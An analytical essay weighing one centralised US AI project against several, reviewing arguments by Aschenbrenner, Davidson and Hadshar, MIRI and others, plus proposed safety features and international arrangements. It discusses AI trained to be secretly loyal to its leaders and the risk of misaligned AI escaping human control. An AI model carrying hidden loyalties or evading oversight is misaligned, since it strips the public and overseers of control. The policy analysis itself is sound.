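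The history of fusion illustrates a risk of centralising AI research, though it is too disputed to show that centralising slows research. Testing almost any new idea in AI requires chips, so if one office allocates most of the country's chips, it also decides which ideas researchers can test.

Two projects would avoid some of this risk and keep much of the gain. If they had evenly split the 11.5 million H100e running in the United States at the end of 2025, each would have had 3.3 times as much compute as OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, that difference equals ten months of growth, compared with 16 months for a single project.

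### Who could check the project?

Aschenbrenner thinks private control of superintelligence would be more dangerous than government control. He argues that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. He says American courts, elections and military traditions have restrained those in power for more than two centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed the first time they were tested. He compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, which the country does not keep in check by giving rival companies their own arsenals.

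Davidson and Hadshar fear a company that has merged with the state. They think a merger would concentrate power in three ways:

- It removes competitors with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project's leaders could more easily train the model to be secretly loyal to them, because fewer outsiders would be able to detect it.
- It gives the public less access to advanced AI, because the project has no competitor to keep up with and can hold back its best systems.
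- It ties the project to the government more closely, since a president has more time for one project than for six.

Together these factors raise the risk of a coup and, in the worst case, a permanent dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it.

Davidson and Hadshar accept that lawmakers could limit a single project. They might let private companies adapt and sell its models, for instance, and forbid the project to lobby politicians or buy media companies. But a powerful project could ignore these policies or persuade the government to drop them. A company with competitors, by contrast, loses customers if it withholds its best product, whatever the policy is.

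Aschenbrenner makes a strong case against leaving superintelligence to one unsupervised company, but close government supervision of several companies would also address his concern. His comparison with the armed forces also assumes that existing checks on the military would still work. Generals can help prevent a coup by refusing illegal orders because a coup needs many people to cooperate, but a president with a loyal superintelligence might need far fewer.

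### Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion

Davidson and Hadshar find it very unclear whether a merger into one project would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power while doing little to improve safety or help in the race with China. They list several ways they could be wrong. For example, the government might be unable to secure more than one project or to regulate competing ones, or China might lack the chips to respond.

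Their guess also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their readers do. One commenter argued that if the risk is high, the number of projects hardly matters compared with how careful the first successful one is. An author replied that even then the case for merging would be unclear, because merging could intensify the race with China and so raise the same risk.

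They are more confident that the difference between a good and a bad national project is larger than the difference between one project and several. They therefore recommend work that would help either way, such as better security and ways to detect secret loyalties. Another commenter argued that the president and a few advisers will probably decide whether to centralise, but people lower down will work out how, and outsiders have a better chance of influencing those people.

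### A national project as MIRI sees it

MIRI, a research nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments intervene, is much more pessimistic. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a US National Project in which the government races to build advanced AI and then controls AI development worldwide. To succeed, it would have to:

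- stay ahead of other countries
- keep dangerous AI away from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome any limits of hardware and software
- avoid building misaligned AI
- turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other states
- prevent its own leaders from seizing power

They compare the project with three other scenarios. In the "light-touch" one, private companies continue much as they do now. In another, states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They favour the third, an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI everywhere, followed by an international halt.

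| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Harmful lock-in" means that the world becomes stuck with bad rulers or values. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. According to them, a national project is better than the present arrangement only at preventing misuse, and worse on war and lock-in. A reader who thinks alignment is easier than MIRI does would lower the first column for both arrangements, but would still have to weigh a lower risk of misuse against a higher risk of war and dictatorship.

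Scher's earlier argument for fewer projects is compatible with this. He wanted a careful process that draws from the urn as rarely as possible, but a project built to win a race would keep drawing. An off switch would also require control over chips, but governments would use that control to stop large training runs instead of directing more chips to one developer.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, and asks how to make a government project less dangerous if it happens. She proposes seven features, drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. These features are informed opinion, and nobody has tried them together in an AI project.

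| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff must report dangerous capabilities, and can dissent without fear of punishment |
| Pause protocols | Staff or leaders can stop work, and each new stage needs evidence that it is safe |
| Board oversight | A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, can block new models |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks how the project manages risk, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
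| Geopolitics division | Specialists follow rival projects and prepare for theft, attack or a power grab |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with international agreements |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI may do in research, and people supervise it more closely as it speeds up |

She suggests a version of CRITIC for urgent reports. American intelligence agencies have used CRITIC since 1959 to warn the president of threats. In its first year, the system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

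She also wants staff to report whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount. When she wrote, company policies called for new tests after a 2-fold increase at OpenAI, 4-fold at Anthropic and 6-fold at Google DeepMind. If a national project scaled up from Grok 3 to a run 500 times as large, OpenAI's rule would require eight tests, Anthropic's four and DeepMind's three, counting compute alone.

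The board is probably the most important of the seven, because the others mostly produce warnings that somebody has to act on. But its authority would be fragile if the president could bypass it. Congress could strengthen that authority by requiring the board's approval before officials release chips for a larger training run, since the project cannot do without them.

### Arrangements between one project and many

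A government can have a say in frontier AI without giving one developer most of the country's chips. Four intermediate arrangements would allow this, and they differ mainly in who allocates compute.

| Arrangement | Who trains frontier models | Who allocates the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed developers with a public reserve | Several companies | The companies, except for the reserve, which a public body shares out |
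| One pre-training project | A central project, while companies adapt and sell its models | The state for pre-training, the market for everything else |
| Allied public-private partnership | A joint project of the United States, its allies and companies | The partners, under whatever voting rules they agree |
| International project | A body set up by treaty | The member states |

Belfield provides a basis for the first arrangement by proposing that only developers who submit to government oversight be allowed to gather enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. They would first have to assess the run's risks, protect the model from theft and let auditors check the use of large data centres. Regulators could deny chips to a reckless company but would not choose a winner.

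A public reserve would give the government some compute for safety tests, universities and emergencies. Reserving a tenth of the compute running in the United States at the end of 2025 would have given it 1.15 million H100e, almost as much as Anthropic used, and left the rest with the companies.

Under the second arrangement, proposed in the discussion of the essay, a central project would do all the pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks, and the law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell them. This would end the domestic race to train ever larger models, and the central project could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits to influence politics. However, the project would still have the newest model before anyone else, and the proposer admitted that more work was needed to show that its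 power could be reliably limited.

Belfield's allied partnership would move frontier training into well-guarded facilities shared by the United States, its allies and companies. It would start with a pilot, expand if the pilot succeeded, then take in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Countries would join because members get the chips. He thinks such a project would be more legitimate and less provocative than a purely national one.

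His plan assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more compute. He expects a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100e, which almost no company could afford alone. If developers learn to train such models with far fewer chips or across many ordinary sites, the partnership will have less to offer its members, and outsiders will be harder to stop.

An international project could also include China. One commenter on the essay argued that there is a stronger case for merging American and Chinese projects than for merging American projects with each other, since no government can regulate a race between the two countries. But the two countries show little sign of agreeing to this, and each side's scientists could take what they learned home to a secret project. Another commenter preferred a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition coordinates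 the development of several AGIs so that no single one has all the power.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts a treaty in plain English, though its author presents it as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong. In a January 2026 interview, Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discussed an "Intelsat model", named after the US-led consortium that ran a global communications satellite network. The model treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project.

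Members of any such coalition would find it hard to agree on voting rules. Even a coalition of every country except China would have about 80% of its chips in the United States. Allocating votes by share of chips would let the United States decide everything alone, and under any other rule it could still override its partners by ordering the data centres on its territory to serve someone else. To give the other members real influence, the coalition would have to build much of its new capacity in their countries.
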